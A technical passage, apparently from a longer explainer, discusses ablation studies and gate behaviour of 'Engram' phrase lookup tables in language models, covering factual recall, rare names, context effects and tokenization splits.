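Cheng and colleagues tested what a trained 27-billion-parameter model uses its table for by suppressing the table's output and leaving everything else unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading tests, which supply a text containing the answer, it kept 81 to 93 percent. The researchers conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

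That is a fair description of this model, but a model can also store facts without a table. The baseline, which had no table, scored only 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA and 0.2 points lower on PopQA, so it must have stored nearly as many of these facts in its weights. When the model had a table, training put the facts there, and the rest of the model came to depend on it. Cheng and colleagues also warn that removing the table's output may itself cause some errors, because the model never trained without it.

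Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, ran the same kind of test on two of the released models by setting every number in the tables to zero.

| Test | DeepSeek, normal | DeepSeek, tables zeroed | Qwen, normal | Qwen, tables zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
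| CMMLU (Chinese exam subjects) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 30 percent of its PopQA score and 83 percent of its TriviaQA score, while Cheng and colleagues' smaller model kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score. One likely reason for the difference on TriviaQA is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much larger and was trained on about 170 times as many tokens. It may store common facts in several places and rare ones mainly in the table.

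Without its tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave well-formed answers, but with wrong facts, and it kept most of its score on exam questions. The layers can evidently still process ordinary words and most of their meaning. The model mainly loses knowledge about particular names, which is only a small part of word meaning.

### What the gate does with a phrase

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the gate is larger at a rare name than at a common pair of words. The tokenizer splits the title in "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" into "The", "Pian", "opl" and "ayers". At "The", the last two tokens are "of The", which the table treats as "of the". This pair had occurred about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, and the gate was 0.035. The pairs ending at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers" had each occurred at most 15 times, and the gates there were between 0.20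 and 0.26. At "ayers", the four-token lookup covers the whole title.

The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but when Chen and colleagues stored the table with about one bit per number instead of eight, it answered Ellen Gilchrist. The tables therefore contribute details that affect the answer. However, the rows don't necessarily contain the author's name. Like the vectors that Dobler and colleagues trained, they may only help the layers retrieve it, and an inexact row could lead to the wrong author.

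The same pattern held over 4,000 questions. Chen and colleagues estimated each lookup's contribution from its gate and the size of its vector. In the first Engram layer, pairs that occurred more than 1,000 times in the sample accounted for 32 percent of the two-token lookups but only 3.8 percent of the estimated contribution. Rows that no pair in the sample had used accounted for 14 percent of the lookups and 23 percent of the contribution. The released model therefore relies on its table less for stock phrases like "by the way", and more for unusual combinations such as names, than Cheng and colleagues' pictures suggest.

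Context also affects how much of a stored vector the model uses. The second Engram layer looked up the same row for "a good" in "key to a good holiday" and "there is a good and clear reason", but the total squared gate was 0.0456 in the first phrase and 0.0008 in the second, a 57-fold difference.

Some of the difference in this example may come from the table rather than from what the layers computed about the context. The model also looks up the last three and four tokens, so "to a good" selects different rows from "is a good", and those rows help determine the gate along with the hidden state.

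In ordinary English text, which row the model looked up explained 92 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the squared gate at layer 2 and 67 percent at layer 15, counting only rows looked up at least five times. Early in the model, the gate depends mostly on the phrase itself. By layer 15, the hidden state contains more information from the context, and the same row's strength varies much more from one sentence to another.

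### Words that miss their row

Engram selects rows by exact token sequences, which limits how much it can help with the disrupted words that make token vectors puzzling. With GPT-J's splits, Engram would give "sign" + "ature" and "SIGN" + "ATURE" the same shared IDs, so both would fetch the same rows. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses the original token IDs, so it would fetch different rows for each.

Shared IDs help only when the tokenizer splits the word in the same places. "s" + "IGN" + "ATURE" doesn't match "sign" + "ature", whether the lookup uses the last two tokens or all three. After a space, " signature" is a single token, so its two-token lookup also includes the previous word. A misspelling usually changes the token sequence too. If someone writes the word in single letters, a four-token lookup covers only four letters. In all these cases, the layers still have to identify the word.

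Testing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on questions split into characters, with its tables switched on and off, would show how well its layers recover words from characters. A model trained with phrase tables might do this less well than an ordinary one, because its layers had less need to learn how. Or it might do just as well, since the tables can't cover every name and spelling in its training text and the layers would still have to learn to handle the rest.

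*Lngram* (2026) selects rows using codes that the model computes from its hidden states, rather than exact token sequences. If the hidden states for "signature" and a misspelled version were similar enough, both could lead to the same row, but the layers before the lookup would already have recognised the word.
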